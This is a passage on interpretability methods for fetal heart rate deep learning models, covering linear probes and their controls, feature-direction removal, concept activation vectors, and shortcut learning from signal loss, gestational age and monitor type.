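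For fetal traces, it is better to measure the variability of each of the 400 inputs first and then average those values. They are never negative, so they can't cancel out. Comparing this average with the average for 400 randomly chosen inputs would show whether the traces that activate the filter most strongly have unusual variability.

Malik and colleagues also compared the filters' responses with the sleep labels. Six filters were associated with being awake and four with being asleep. Responses near the end of the five minutes were the most informative, as expected, because the label describes the last 30 seconds. This is better evidence than the curves, because a network that relied on the wrong part of the recording would not have shown this pattern.

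They also plotted the network's last layer, using principal component analysis (PCA). Each PCA axis is a weighted sum of the features, so it has a definite meaning, unlike a UMAP axis. The waking and sleeping periods formed two groups, with some exceptions, as one would expect in a layer that feeds the classifier.

Malik and colleagues caution that their analysis applies to only one trained version of the network, because retraining could produce different features. The same is true of LARA's plot. Training several copies of LARA from different random starting weights would show whether noisy abnormal segments are outliers in every copy or only in the one Lin and colleagues examined.

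## Predicting clinical measurements from the deep features

A linear probe is a regression that predicts a clinical measurement, such as the baseline, from a network's deep features. The network itself stays frozen. Researchers run traces through it, store the deep features and fit only the probe's own weights. A baseline probe for LARA would be

predicted baseline = c + v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v₁₀₂₄z₁₀₂₄

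where the z's are the deep features and the v's are the weights. If the probe works on patients who played no part in fitting it, the features encode the baseline.

The usual measure of success is

R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)²

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. For three fetuses with baselines of 130, 140 and 150 and predictions of 133, 140 and 147, R² is 1 − 18/200 = 0.91. If the baselines were 135, 140 and 145 and the errors were the same size, R² would be 1 − 18/50 = 0.64. R² therefore depends on how much the fetuses differ as well as on how good the predictions are.

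ECG research usually uses "linear probing" in another sense. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) and *Position* (2026) describe linear classifiers that predict diagnoses or outcomes from frozen features. A good result shows that the features are useful, but not which properties of the signal they contain.

### Controls for a probe

The first control is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. For example, if a filter has random weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 0.7, its average response on a long trace is almost exactly 0.7 times the average heart rate. A probe could therefore recover the baseline almost perfectly from an untrained network, so only an improvement over the untrained copy is evidence of learning.

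The second control replaces the deep features with a few simple statistics of the trace, such as the mean, standard deviation and share of missing signal. Short-term variability (STV) in milliseconds depends partly on the baseline, so the mean heart rate alone might predict it with an R² of 0.30. If the deep features reached 0.35, they might contain little information about variability beyond what the baseline provides.

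To check the procedure, the researcher shuffles the targets by giving all segments from one fetus the average baseline of another, then refits the probe. R² on the test data should be zero or negative. If it is clearly positive, segments from the same fetus are probably in both the fitting and the test data, and the probe is relying on features that identify the fetus. Shuffling segment by segment would not reveal this error, because segments from one fetus would no longer share a value.

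This matters for LARA because the baseline varies mostly between fetuses. A probe with 1,024 weights could easily memorise the baselines of the 64 women's fetuses in the training set. Ridge regression reduces this problem by penalising large weights. R² would still be very uncertain because the test set has only 22 women. Recalculating R² on many random samples of whole patients, as *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026) did for adult ECGs, would estimate that uncertainty.

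The last control is to fit and test the probe on normal traces alone, which removes the effect of the label. Suppose half of the traces are abnormal, with an average baseline of 155 beats per minute compared with 140 for the normal ones, and a standard deviation of 10 within each group. Across all the traces, features that encoded only the label would then predict the baseline with an R² of 0.36.

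### A probe of an Oxford network

Tolladay and colleagues measured how well they could predict clinical quantities from the deep features of the Oxford network that compresses and rebuilds five-minute traces. They used recordings made at 27 to 36 weeks, before labour, with 10,485 from pregnancies with normal outcomes and 14,746 from those with adverse outcomes. Adverse outcomes included stillbirth, infection, breathing problems and at least a week in intensive care.

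The network uses transformers rather than convolutions, so it can relate any moment in a signal to any other. One small transformer processes the trace, and another processes a breakdown of the trace into frequencies. The network combines the results into a set of latent variables, which are its deep features. A decoder rebuilds the trace from these, and a single output layer turns them into a risk score. This makes the network a supervised variational autoencoder. "Variational" means that the network gives each latent variable a range of values and draws from it at random, and "supervised" means that training also uses the outcomes.

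The best version had an AUC of 0.752 for single segments and 0.779 for whole recordings. The reported sensitivity and specificity for whole recordings, both 82.6%, look too high for that AUC. A yes-or-no flag with those values would have an AUC of 0.826, and a graded score should normally do at least as well as the flag derived from it. The segment figures have the same problem, so the AUCs are probably more reliable.

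The table shows how well the latent variables predicted each measurement in the test segments.

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.91 |
| Change in baseline from start to end of the segment | 0.64 |
| Deviation of the baseline from about 140 | 0.29 |
| Short-term and long-term variability, number of decelerations | Below 0.1 |

Tolladay and colleagues conclude that the network represents baseline features well and variability only weakly. The outcome label can't explain the baseline result, since no measurement had an R² above 0.05 with the outcome. But they don't report controls with an untrained network or shuffled targets. An untrained copy might also encode the baseline well, so the 0.91 doesn't show that the network learned to do so through training. They also split the data by recording, so recordings of the same fetus could be in both the training and test sets.

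The probing method also works on a convolutional network, because it needs only a list of features for each trace. The final step is similar too, since both this network and LARA calculate the risk with one output layer. However, the R² values don't apply to LARA. It was never trained to rebuild a trace, and its graders deducted the same point for a baseline of 165 as for one of 180, so keeping the exact baseline was less useful for its task.

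### Why the baseline comes first

A network with limited room that is trained to minimise reconstruction error will store the baseline before the rapid fluctuations. Suppose baselines differ between fetuses with a standard deviation of 10 beats per minute, while the rapid fluctuations within a trace have a standard deviation of 2. Ignoring the baseline adds 10² = 100 to the average squared error, while ignoring the fluctuations adds only 2² = 4. The baseline also takes a single number to store, whereas the exact course of the fluctuations takes hundreds.

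The network's average squared error was 5.6. If the unit is squared beats per minute, the typical error is about 2.4 beats per minute, which is large enough for the network to miss small fluctuations entirely. This is consistent with the rebuilt traces being too smooth.

The number of decelerations is hard to predict for different reasons. A dip of 15 beats counts as a deceleration but a dip of 14 does not, so two nearly identical traces can have different counts. A deceleration can also occur anywhere in the five minutes. Predicting the depth of the largest dip would be a fairer test of whether the features encode decelerations.

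### A weak probe and a strong link with the score

In the same analysis, the deep features also encoded the standard deviation of the heart rate over the whole segment only weakly. Yet of all the measurements, it had the strongest link with the predicted risk (R² = 0.32). Tolladay and colleagues suggest that the network may use complex combinations of features that don't match clinical measurements. They also note that the standard deviation includes accelerations and decelerations, which their variability measures leave out.

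That explanation doesn't fully account for the combination. If the logit is a weighted sum of the latent variables, a probe could use the same weights, so an ordinary least-squares probe would predict the standard deviation at least as well as the logit does. An R² well below 0.32 therefore suggests that the probe was too restricted or that the risk score depends nonlinearly on the latent variables.

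Both are plausible. Tolladay and colleagues used partial least squares, a regression method that finds directions in which the features and the measurement vary together. It favours directions with large variation, such as the baseline, and if it keeps only a few directions, it can miss one that varies less but predicts the measurement better. The output layer also takes normalised latent variables as input. If the software normalises each trace separately, it divides by the overall size of that trace's latent variables, which is a nonlinear step.

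A linear probe can also miss information that the features contain. Suppose one latent variable represents a slow wave. It is +6 for a trace that first rises by 6 beats, −6 for one that first falls by 6, and 0 for a flat trace. Both waves have a standard deviation of 4.2, and the flat trace has a standard deviation of 0. The best straight line for predicting standard deviation from this variable is horizontal, so R² is 0. Using the square of the variable instead gives an R² of 1. Something similar may have happened here, because changing most of the network's latent variables added wave-like patterns to the rebuilt trace.

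The table shows the same effect clearly. R² is 0.91 for the baseline but 0.29 for its deviation from 140, even though the baseline determines the deviation exactly. The deviation must be an absolute value, because a signed deviation would have the same R² as the baseline.

The decoder rebuilds each trace from the latent variables alone, so whatever it reproduces must be encoded in them. With a typical error of 2.4 beats per minute, a segment with a standard deviation of 10 would be rebuilt with a standard deviation between 7.6 and 12.4. The latent variables therefore encode the overall standard deviation reasonably well, even though the probe could hardly recover it. The R² for short-term variability was similarly low, but the cause may be different. The rebuilt traces lose small fluctuations, so the latent variables may not encode short-term variability at all.

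Adding squared features to the probe, or using a small neural network as the probe, would find more of this information. But a flexible probe can also calculate the measurement itself, just as a program can from the raw trace, so comparison with an untrained network is even more important than it is for a linear probe.

An R² of 0.32 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57, but it doesn't show whether more variation raised or lowered the risk. In a six-hour example from a normal pregnancy, stretches with very low variability got much higher scores, as clinicians would expect. One recording is weak evidence, though, and the correlation could also come from something that accompanies low variability.

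### What moving along a direction adds

Tolladay and colleagues also shifted the deep features along the direction most closely associated with each measurement and rebuilt the traces. Shifting along the baseline-shift direction tilted the trace. Shifting along the direction for short-term variability increased the fluctuations but also changed the baseline, while the direction for long-term variability had very little effect on the trace.

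They take the mixed effect as a sign that the network has captured the known inverse relationship between baseline and variability. That may be right, but the regression could also produce a mixed direction just because the two measurements are correlated in the recordings. To help separate these explanations, they could adjust both the variability measurement and the latent variables for the baseline before fitting the variability direction.

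During training, penalising latent variables that depend on one another can give cleaner directions, but it can also lower the AUC and increase the reconstruction error. With the strictest target, the average AUC was 0.574 and the reconstruction error 20.6, compared with 0.740 and 5.6 when the penalty had practically no effect.

The rebuilt traces show how the decoder's output changes along a direction. The risk score comes from the output layer, so a researcher also has to record it at each step to see how it changes. Tolladay and colleagues instead compared the scores with the positions of real traces along these directions and found modest correlations (R² of at most 0.28).

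Training can also require a network to encode clinical measurements. In *PRISM-CTG*, Wong, Shankar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on more than 250,000 hours of mostly unlabelled recordings. Its training tasks included predicting a code derived from 17 measured features, such as baseline and short-term variability, and predicting the mother's age, the gestational age and the time to birth. Removing both kinds of target reduced average performance on later tasks by 3.95%. The clinical targets seem to help, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the measured features from that of the patient data. It also doesn't show that a classifier built on the network uses the baseline or the variability.

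### Removing a direction from the features

LARA could encode a quantity without using it. The logit changes only when the deep features change along the direction given by the output weights, so a probe can predict the baseline from any of the other 1,023 independent directions, which have no effect on the score.

To test use, one can remove the direction associated with a measurement and recalculate the score. If v is that direction, scaled to a length of 1, the new features are

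z − [v · (z − average z)] × v

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The operation moves every trace to the average position along v and leaves the rest of its features unchanged.

In the toy network, the trace with the dip has an average fall of 10 and an average rise of 7.5. Suppose the averages over all traces are 6 and 5.5. The direction for total swing weights falls and rises equally, so removing it subtracts 3 from each feature, leaving 7 and 4.5. With output weights of 0.2 and 0.1, the logit drops from 0.75 to −0.15, so the network uses the swing. If the weights were 0.2 and −0.2 instead, removing the direction would not change the logit.

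One removal may not be enough. Every trace now has the same total of 11.5, but the difference between its falls and rises is unchanged. If traces with more swing also tend to have a larger difference, a new probe could still recover some of the swing. A method called LEACE removes, in a single calculation, all the information about a quantity that a linear probe could recover. The researcher should then check that probes for other measurements still work. If removing variability also removes information about the baseline, a change in the score could come from the loss of either.

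The change in score also needs to be compared with the changes caused by other removals, such as removing a random direction that varies as much from trace to trace. Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026) made such comparisons in *CADENCE*, a study of a large network trained on adult ECGs. They first used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's features as a much longer list with only a few entries active at a time, in order to separate properties that share the same features. Their autoencoder converted 768 features into 8,192 entries, which they call atoms, with about 128 active on average.

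They then trained linear predictors on the original features for four targets, including left bundle branch block and death within a year. For each target, they switched off the atom that contributed most to the predictor's logit. Across 80 ECGs per target, the logit fell by 0.62 for bundle branch block and by 0.27 for death. Switching off a random atom of similar frequency and strength, or an atom for a different heart condition, had no effect.

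Much of this result follows from the choice of atoms, so it is weaker evidence of use than it looks. The target atom was the largest contributor to the logit, so removing it had to lower the logit. The direction of the atom for the other condition had no influence on the predictor, so removing that atom could hardly have any effect. The researchers also trained the predictors themselves, so the test shows what those predictors use, not what the original network uses for its own task. For LARA, the direction could be chosen with a probe for variability, without looking at the output weights, so that the effect of removing it would not be built in. Testing LARA's own output layer would avoid relying on separately trained predictors.

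### How much the atoms improve on the original features

Duan and colleagues report that the best single atom identified diagnoses with an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best original feature, but they had over ten times as many atoms as features to choose from. When probes used all the atoms or all the features, the gap shrank, with AUCs of 0.946 for the atoms and 0.929 for the features. Even that gap may not come from the atoms themselves, because the comparison used each atom's highest value in a recording but each feature's average, which dilutes brief events such as a single abnormal heartbeat.

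*ECG-InterpBench* includes a useful control for this kind of selection. Duan trained sparse autoencoders on six ECG networks and looked for the atom that best matched each of 49 measurements, such as heart rate. He chose the atoms on training data and tested them on other patients. The average correlation was between 0.27 and 0.35, depending on the network. He then repeated the selection with the same number of random directions in place of the learned atoms. The learned atoms' correlations were only 0.034 to 0.088 higher.

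Most of the apparent match therefore came from information already in the network's features and from having thousands of candidates. The random directions still used a trained network's features, so they do not replace a comparison with an untrained network. Autoencoders trained from different random starts found only partly similar atoms, so a clinical name for an atom in one run may not apply to any atom in another run.

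LARA would be difficult to study this way. Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik trained their autoencoder on about nine million short segments from 150,000 ECGs, while LARA's training recordings came from 64 women. With so little data, linear probes for a few measurements chosen in advance are more realistic.

### Concept activation vectors

Some clinical signs are easier to mark as present or absent than to measure. A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's internal responses that represents such a sign. The test has five steps:

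1. Collect traces with the sign, such as late decelerations, and similar traces without it.
2. Run both groups through the network and store the responses of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the groups. Its weights, scaled to a length of 1, are the concept vector v.
4. For each trace of interest, calculate how fast the logit rises as the responses move along v. This sensitivity is the gradient of the logit multiplied by v, entry by entry, and added up.
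5. Count the share of traces with a positive sensitivity, and compare it with the shares for vectors made from random groups of traces.

This tests whether the network uses a clinical measurement and whether that measurement raises or lowers the predicted risk. If late decelerations had a negative sensitivity, moving the deep features towards them would lower the predicted risk.

The choice of layer is critical for a network like LARA. At the deep features, the gradient of the logit is the list of output weights, which is the same for every trace. With output weights of 0.2 and 0.1 and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is always 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20, so the share in step 5 is 100%. For a vector of (−0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is always −0.04 and the share is 0%, although the effect is tiny. Random vectors also give either 0% or 100%, so the share carries almost no information.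 Using the risk score instead of the logit makes the size of the sensitivity vary from trace to trace but doesn't change its sign.

The test therefore has to use an earlier layer, with non-linear steps between it and the logit. In the toy network, one non-linear step replaces negative responses with zero. Suppose a concept vector raises the fall filter's responses equally at every position before this step. Without the scaling to length 1, the sensitivity is 0.2 for a trace that falls throughout, 0.1 for one that falls half the time and 0 for one that only rises. In a deeper network, even the sign can vary between traces. For example, the sensitivity to a fast baseline might have opposite signs in quiet and active traces, and the share of positive sensitivities would show this.

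Earlier layers produce a response for every filter at every position, so 64 filters and 600 positions would give 38,400 numbers per trace. The public Czech database has 86 recordings with late decelerations, which would be far too few to find a reliable direction among so many numbers. A classifier could also learn where in the window the decelerations occurred. Averaging each filter's responses over time before fitting the classifier avoids both problems, and the resulting vector can be applied equally at every position.

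The two groups should also match in other respects. If traces with late decelerations have more signal loss than those without, the concept vector will partly represent signal loss. A positive sensitivity would then not be evidence that the network uses the decelerations.

### Adding measured features to the network

Developers can also supply clinical features directly. Mendis, Karmakar and colleagues (2026) present Fusion ResNet in *Fusing Tabular Features and Deep Learning for Fetal Heart Rate Analysis*. The model predicts whether cord pH will be below 7.05. It combines a residual convolutional network that processes the heart rate with a second network that processes a table of clinical features. The second network is easier to interpret because its inputs are named, but the convolutional network is still as hard to interpret as LARA.

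If such a table improves the predictions, the implications for the convolutional network depend on the table's contents. Facts about the mother or the pregnancy may add information that the trace lacks, so a gain from them wouldn't reveal a fault in the network. But baseline and variability are calculated from the trace, so if adding them helps, the network on its own either failed to extract something useful from its input or extracted it without using it well.

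These invented AUCs show how the comparison could turn out for features measured from the trace.

| Measured features alone | Network alone | Both | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | Each captures something that the other misses |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | The network probably captures what is useful in the measured features, or a substitute for it |
| 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.75 | The measured features barely predict the outcome, so the network may or may not encode them |

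The third case is a real possibility for a sign like 50 minutes of reduced variability, which added nothing to the other patterns in the Swedish data. A network could ignore that sign completely, and giving the network that information would still not improve its predictions.

A gain in accuracy also doesn't identify which feature the network was missing if researchers add many at once. *A deep feature fusion network for fetal state assessment* describes an earlier system that combined a convolutional and recurrent network with a set of heart rate measurements. It reached a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 74% on the public Czech database, and its developers say the combination improved accuracy. But that database has only 552 recordings, and a network may fail to learn a measurement from so few examples that it would learn from 50,000. The gain may therefore be due more to the small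 amount of data than to a general limitation of convolutional networks.

A simpler test leaves the original network unchanged. For births that played no part in training, researchers can fit

logit of the outcome = a + b × network's logit + c × STV

If c clearly differs from zero, STV contains information about the outcome that the network's score lacks. Repeating this test for each measurement would show which ones the score does not fully reflect. The test also avoids a problem with joint training, in which the convolutional part gains less from learning the baseline or the variability because the table already supplies them. A probe of Fusion ResNet's convolutional part could therefore detect little of a measurement that the same network would have learned if trained without the table.

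## Signal loss, prematurity and other shortcuts

A network can respond correctly to late decelerations and still owe much of its accuracy to something else. Suppose it calculates

logit = −3 + 1 × number of late decelerations + 5 × share of missing signal

Edits and probes test only the features that a researcher thinks of, so a network can pass them while relying on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not the clinical sign of interest. For example, inserting a late deceleration may raise the logit by 1, as it should. But if most recordings have no late decelerations, and the share of missing signal ranges from 0 to 60%, the gaps can change the logit by up to 3 and largely determine which recordings rank highest.

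### Signal loss in the Czech database

Mendis, Palaniswami and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid detection of fetal compromise using input length invariant deep learning*, trained a convolutional network called FHR-LINet on the last hour of each recording in the public Czech database. They counted 40 babies with a cord pH below 7.05 as compromised. (Other studies count 44, probably because they include a pH of exactly 7.05.) Before training, they replaced heart rates below 50 or above 200 beats per minute, and sudden jumps of more than 25, with zeros. They interpolated gaps shorter than 15 seconds but left longer ones as zeros. The network averages its filters' responses over time, so the share of zeros could easily influence the score.

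FIGO generally considers a trace acceptable for interpretation only if less than 20% of the signal is missing. In the Czech database, 59% of the normal recordings met that limit, but only 32% of the compromised ones did. A rule that ignored the heart rate and flagged every recording over the limit would find 68% of the compromised babies and wrongly flag 41% of the others. That gives an AUC of (0.68 + 0.59)/2, or about 0.64. FHR-LINet found 65% of the compromised babies while wrongly flagging only 20% of the others, so it does more than apply this rule. It could still be combining missing signal with real clinical signs.

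Mendis and colleagues also varied the limit on signal loss from 10% to 100%. At each limit, they trained the network only on segments within it and automatically classed test segments above it as normal. The table shows the share of compromised babies the network detected when it wrongly flagged 20% of the others.

| How the network processed the hour | At most 10% loss allowed | No limit |
|---|---|---|
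| All at once | 10% | 65% |
| First 15 minutes, then 5 more at a time | 29.5% | 65% |
| Separate 15-minute windows | 36% | 57.5% |

Sensitivity rose as Mendis and colleagues allowed more signal loss, but their rule for test segments would produce a rise even if the network ignored the gaps. With a 20% limit, 68% of the compromised recordings automatically count as normal when the network processes the hour all at once, so no network could find more than 32% of these babies. A network that ignored gaps and detected 65% of the compromised babies it assessed, whatever their signal loss, would find only 21% of all compromised babies with this limit (0.65 × 32%). Mendis and colleagues acknowledge this effect. Stricter limits also leave fewer segments for training, which could lower sensitivity too.

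The experiment doesn't rule out a shortcut either. A network that only counted zeros would also do better without a limit, because the limit removes the recordings with the most zeros. A better check would be to calculate the AUC of the network trained without a limit separately for groups of recordings with similar amounts of loss. If the network only counted zeros, its AUC would fall to about 0.5 in each group. But the Czech database is too small for this check to settle the question. Only about 13 compromised recordings have less than 20% loss, so an AUC of 0.75 in that group would have a standard error of about 0.08.

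### Why compromised babies lose more signal

The link between signal loss and poor outcomes also appears outside the Czech hospital. Karmakar, Mendis and colleagues, in *Impact of missing electronic fetal monitoring signals on perinatal asphyxia*, analysed 32,242 labours at a Melbourne hospital, 860 of which ended in asphyxia by their definition. Labours missing more than 30% of the signal in the last hour had 1.58 times the odds of asphyxia, after adjustment for differences between the mothers, pregnancies and labours. In the Czech database, the odds were 2.30 times as high, although the confidence interval was wide (1.08 to 4.91).

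Karmakar and colleagues suggest that persistent signal loss could be an early sign that a fetus is in trouble. Gaps can also come from preprocessing. Mendis and colleagues replaced every heart rate below 50 with a zero, which would have turned the lowest part of a severe bradycardia into missing signal. A network that responded to such gaps would be responding partly to the fetus's condition.

Other causes of poor signal, such as the mother's obesity or movement, have little to do with the fetus's heart. The type of delivery may matter too. In Melbourne, 18% of the labours with poor signal ended in a vacuum delivery, compared with 8% of the rest.

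Gaps in the signal can also reflect what the staff did. In *Predicting Fetal Acidemia Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Breda, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained only on births with a valid signal for at least 70% of the last 30 minutes. This left only vaginal births, probably because staff disconnect the monitor before a caesarean. Without the requirement, a network could learn that a long gap at the end means a caesarean, which is more likely after an alarming trace. The requirement prevents this, but it also excludes babies whose traces led to a caesarean.

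Interpolating the gaps doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut, because a network can learn to recognise the unnaturally smooth stretches. This may be why Asfaw and colleagues' network predicted slightly higher risks for traces with more missing signal, even though the researchers had filled the gaps.

### The mother's heart rate and other recording errors

To test CleanCTG, Wong and colleagues had clinicians mark the recording errors in 10,190 minutes of CTG from Oxford, all recorded before labour.

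| Error | Minutes containing it | Share of total time |
|---|---|---|
| Missing signal | 25.5% | 5.4% |
| Mother's heart rate | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Isolated spikes | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Doubled heart rate | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| Halved heart rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |

CleanCTG first identifies the errors in each minute, using the surrounding ten minutes as context. It corrects halved and doubled heart rates by multiplying them by 2 and 0.5 respectively. Separate transformer networks reconstruct the trace where there is missing signal, a spike or the mother's heart rate. A final step selects either the original or the corrected value at each moment, which leaves clean stretches almost unchanged. On the clinicians' recordings, CleanCTG detected errors with a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 94%, so some errors would remain.

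Missing signal is the most common of these errors, but recording the mother's heart rate instead of the fetus's may be the most dangerous, because a normal trace from the mother can hide a fetus in trouble. Karmakar and colleagues cite an analysis of 117 deaths reported to the US Food and Drug Administration, which linked 40% of them to probable confusion between the two heart rates. If this confusion is more common in births with poor outcomes, a network could learn to treat the mother's heart rate as a sign of risk and predict some of those outcomes correctly without having learned any fetal pattern.

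Researchers could use CleanCTG's pairs of clean and corrupted traces to test whether adding the mother's heart rate to a trace raises a network's risk score. They could also compare the network's AUC on raw and cleaned recordings. A large drop after cleaning would suggest that the network relied on the errors, although the cleaning might also have removed real variability. Where the monitor also logs the mother's heart rate, researchers could identify the affected stretches using Karmakar and colleagues' definition of confusion, which is when the two rates are within five beats per minute of each other. This check isn't possible with the Czech database, which doesn't include the mother's heart rate.

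### Gestational age

Premature babies are more likely to need intensive care, so a network trained to predict poor outcomes could benefit from estimating gestational age. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Artificial Intelligence-derived Cardiotocography Age as a Digital Biomarker* that a trace contains some of this information. They developed a 1D CNN for this using 61,140 recordings from 11,385 women. In normal pregnancies, its estimates were off by 10.9 days on average and had a correlation of 0.43 with the true age. Judging by the reported errors and correlation, always guessing the average age would have given an average error of about 12 days at most, so the network found only weak information about age in the traces.

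Tolladay and colleagues counted long stays in intensive care as an adverse outcome, so their network could be using prematurity as a shortcut. To find out, they would need to compare normal and adverse pregnancies recorded at the same week of gestation.

Gu and colleagues' analysis shows how gestational age can create a misleading link with outcomes. They used the network's estimate of gestational age minus the true age as a marker of risk. When the network overestimated the age by more than 21 days, 5.3% of recordings came from pregnancies that ended in preterm birth, compared with 1.4% when the estimate was within a week of the true age.

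But a weak estimator tends to give ages near the average, so it overestimates age in early recordings and underestimates it in late ones. Only a fetus recorded before 37 weeks can still be born preterm. The marker could therefore predict preterm birth even if the network had learned nothing about the fetus's health.

In four recordings from one woman, the true gestational ages were 251, 268, 278 and 282 days, and the network's estimates were 249, 242, 249 and 250. Gu and colleagues interpret the growing gap as a sign that the fetus's development was worsening. The fetus did have malformations, but a network that always output 250 would have produced nearly the same gaps.

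Khan, Vatish and Jones (2024), in *PatchCTG*, took more care to rule out gestational age. They used Oxford recordings from weeks 37 to 41 and excluded those with more than 30% of the signal missing. They then matched 9,731 recordings from pregnancies with adverse outcomes to the same number from normal ones, using gestational age, time before birth, the fetus's sex, and the mother's age, body mass index and number of previous births. Their transformer network reached an AUC of 0.77, and differences in these factors are unlikely to explain much of that performance.

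### Time between recording and birth

The fetal heart rate changes as birth approaches. If recordings from one group end closer to birth than those from the other, a network could learn to estimate the time until birth instead of the fetus's condition.

Khan and colleagues tested how much timing matters by restricting the adverse group to recordings made within a set number of days before birth. The AUC was about 0.77 with a seven-day limit and 0.74 with a one-day limit. If they left the normal group unchanged, as their description suggests, the one-day limit made the two groups differ more in timing. A network that relied on timing should then have done better, so the small drop is modest evidence that the network did not rely on it.

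Google researchers used the Czech database to study timing during labour. Asiedu and Young-Lin (2024) describe the work in *Predicting fetal well-being from cardiotocography signals using AI*, and the journal version is *Development and Evaluation of ML Models for Cardiotocography Interpretation* (Chiou, Young-Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers modified CTG-net, trained it on 496 recordings and tested it on the other 56. They compared three definitions of an abnormal outcome: a pH below 7.20, a one-minute Apgar score below 7, or either. With the last definition, the modified network had an AUC of 0.68 in the final 30 minutes of the recording, compared with 0.57 for the original CTG-net trained on the same data.

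Chiou and colleagues then trained and tested the network on other parts of the last 90 minutes. Its performance was more stable for pH than for the Apgar score, which makes sense because the Apgar score depends on more than the oxygen supply. But stable performance isn't evidence that the network learned fetal physiology. If compromised babies' traces have more gaps throughout the last 90 minutes, a network that counts gaps would perform stably too.

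The Google team also found that the AUC for pH differed significantly between recordings with many and few gaps in the contraction signal. The AUC for the Apgar score differed between recordings with many and few gaps in the heart rate. Adding clinical information, such as the mother's age, reduced the difference for pH but increased the differences between demographic and clinical groups.

A difference in AUC between these groups doesn't show that the network uses gaps as a sign of risk, because missing signal also leaves it with less information. Comparing the AUC within each group with the AUC for all recordings together would be more revealing. If the network relied mainly on the number of gaps, it would do much worse within the groups, where that number varies less. However, with 56 test recordings, two equal groups would have only 28 each.

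### Monitors, years and repeated patients

The Czech database includes recordings from both ultrasound sensors and scalp electrodes, which produce different kinds of noise. Clinicians may be more likely to attach an electrode when they are worried about a fetus, so a network could learn to recognise electrode recordings by their noise and use them as a sign of risk.

The recording year can have a similar effect. The Oxford database that Khan and colleagues used covers 1991 to 2024, and monitors, treatment and record-keeping have probably all changed over that time. They didn't match records by year or type of monitor. If adverse outcomes were more common in the records from some years, recognising the type of monitor would help the network predict them.

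PatchCTG rescales every trace to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes some differences between monitors. Rescaling also removes the baseline and the overall size of the fluctuations, both of which matter clinically, and it can leave differences in the fine pattern of the noise. Researchers can check for remaining differences more directly by training a network to predict the monitor or the year from the trace. If it succeeds, they should compare normal and adverse recordings from the same monitor and year, or train on earlier years and test on later ones.

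Repeated recordings of the same fetus often share a label, so if some are in the training data and others in the test data, a network can also do well by recognising the fetus. Lin and colleagues avoided this by testing LARA on women who were not in the training data.

Khan and colleagues describe an 80–20 split of their traces but don't say whether they kept each woman's traces together. They also cut long recordings into one-hour windows, so parts of the same recording may have been on both sides of the split. Retraining the network with all of each woman's traces on one side would show how much this matters, because the AUC would fall if the network had been recognising individual fetuses. The risk is greater in a dataset like Gu and colleagues', which has more than five recordings per woman.

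### Shortcuts that an attention map can miss

If a network relies on a few long gaps in the signal, a faithful attention map should highlight them. Shortcuts such as gestational age or the type of monitor are harder to find because they affect the whole trace. Like low variability, they may barely show on the map.

A shortcut can also change how strongly a network responds to a real clinical sign. Suppose a deceleration normally adds 2 to the logit and the constant is −2, which gives a risk of 0.50. If a squeeze-and-excitation layer, like those in LARA, detects the noise of a newer monitor and multiplies the deceleration filter's responses by 0.4, the deceleration adds only 0.8 and the risk falls to 0.23. The rescaled map is identical for both monitors and shows the deceleration in red, although the monitor causes the entire difference in risk.

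Gu and colleagues trained a network to estimate gestational age and coloured traces according to the gradients of its output. They report that the resulting maps highlighted accelerations and decelerations, as LARA's did, along with stretches of high variability. A map that highlights these events therefore doesn't show that a network is assessing the fetus's health.

### Four tests for a shortcut

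A simple first test is to train a classifier on the pattern of gaps alone, by replacing every valid sample with 1 and every missing one with 0. If its AUC is close to 0.5, the gaps contain little information that a network could exploit. A high AUC means a shortcut is available, but not that the original network uses it.

This comparison is especially important for results on the Czech database. The rule based on 20% signal loss has an AUC of about 0.64. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning of Fetal Heart Rate Outperforms a Foundation Model* reports an AUC of 0.637 on the same database for a network trained on labelled heart rate recordings from elsewhere. That study counted only 29 babies as having acidosis, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the network's result is unimpressive compared with that of a rule that ignores the heart rate.

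The second test pairs each compromised baby with a healthy one whose recording has a similar amount of missing signal and comes from a similar gestational age, year and time before birth. The share of pairs in which the network scores the compromised baby higher is an AUC that these factors can't inflate. If the AUC falls from 0.75 before matching to 0.55 after, most of the original performance probably came from the matched factors or something closely related to them. The test is too strict if a failing fetal heart causes some of the signal loss, because matching on signal loss then also removes some real information about the fetus.

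Researchers can test whether the network uses gaps in the signal by copying the gaps from a compromised baby's recording onto a nearly complete trace and measuring the change in the logit. The added gaps remove evidence, so the network should become less certain, with high scores falling and low scores rising towards the average. If both high and low scores rise instead, the network associates missing signal with danger.

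Finally, researchers can test the network at a second hospital, where a shortcut based on local monitors or routines would probably fail. Park and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.88 at the hospitals that supplied its training data and 0.86 to 0.90 at three others, which makes a purely local shortcut unlikely. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* reports a less clear result for predicting acidosis. On the Czech database, the AUC fell from 0.677 to 0.637 for the network trained only on labelled recordings, but rose from 0.704 to 0.743 for a version first trained without labels. With 29 cases, the standard error is about 0.06, so either change could be due to chance.

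Testing a network at a second hospital can't rule out a shortcut that works at both. Signal loss was linked to asphyxia in both Melbourne and the Czech Republic, so a network that relied on it could do well in either place. Karmakar, Mendis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI–Enabled Prediction of Intrapartum Fetal Asphyxia*, deliberately included measures of recording errors in their model, alongside heart rate features. Its AUC was 0.76 at the hospital where they developed it and between 0.73 and 0.83 in two other groups, one of them the Czech database. Using signal quality openly may be good for prediction. But to check whether a network has learned clinical patterns, researchers should repeat the matching and artificial-gap tests at the second hospital as well as report the AUC.
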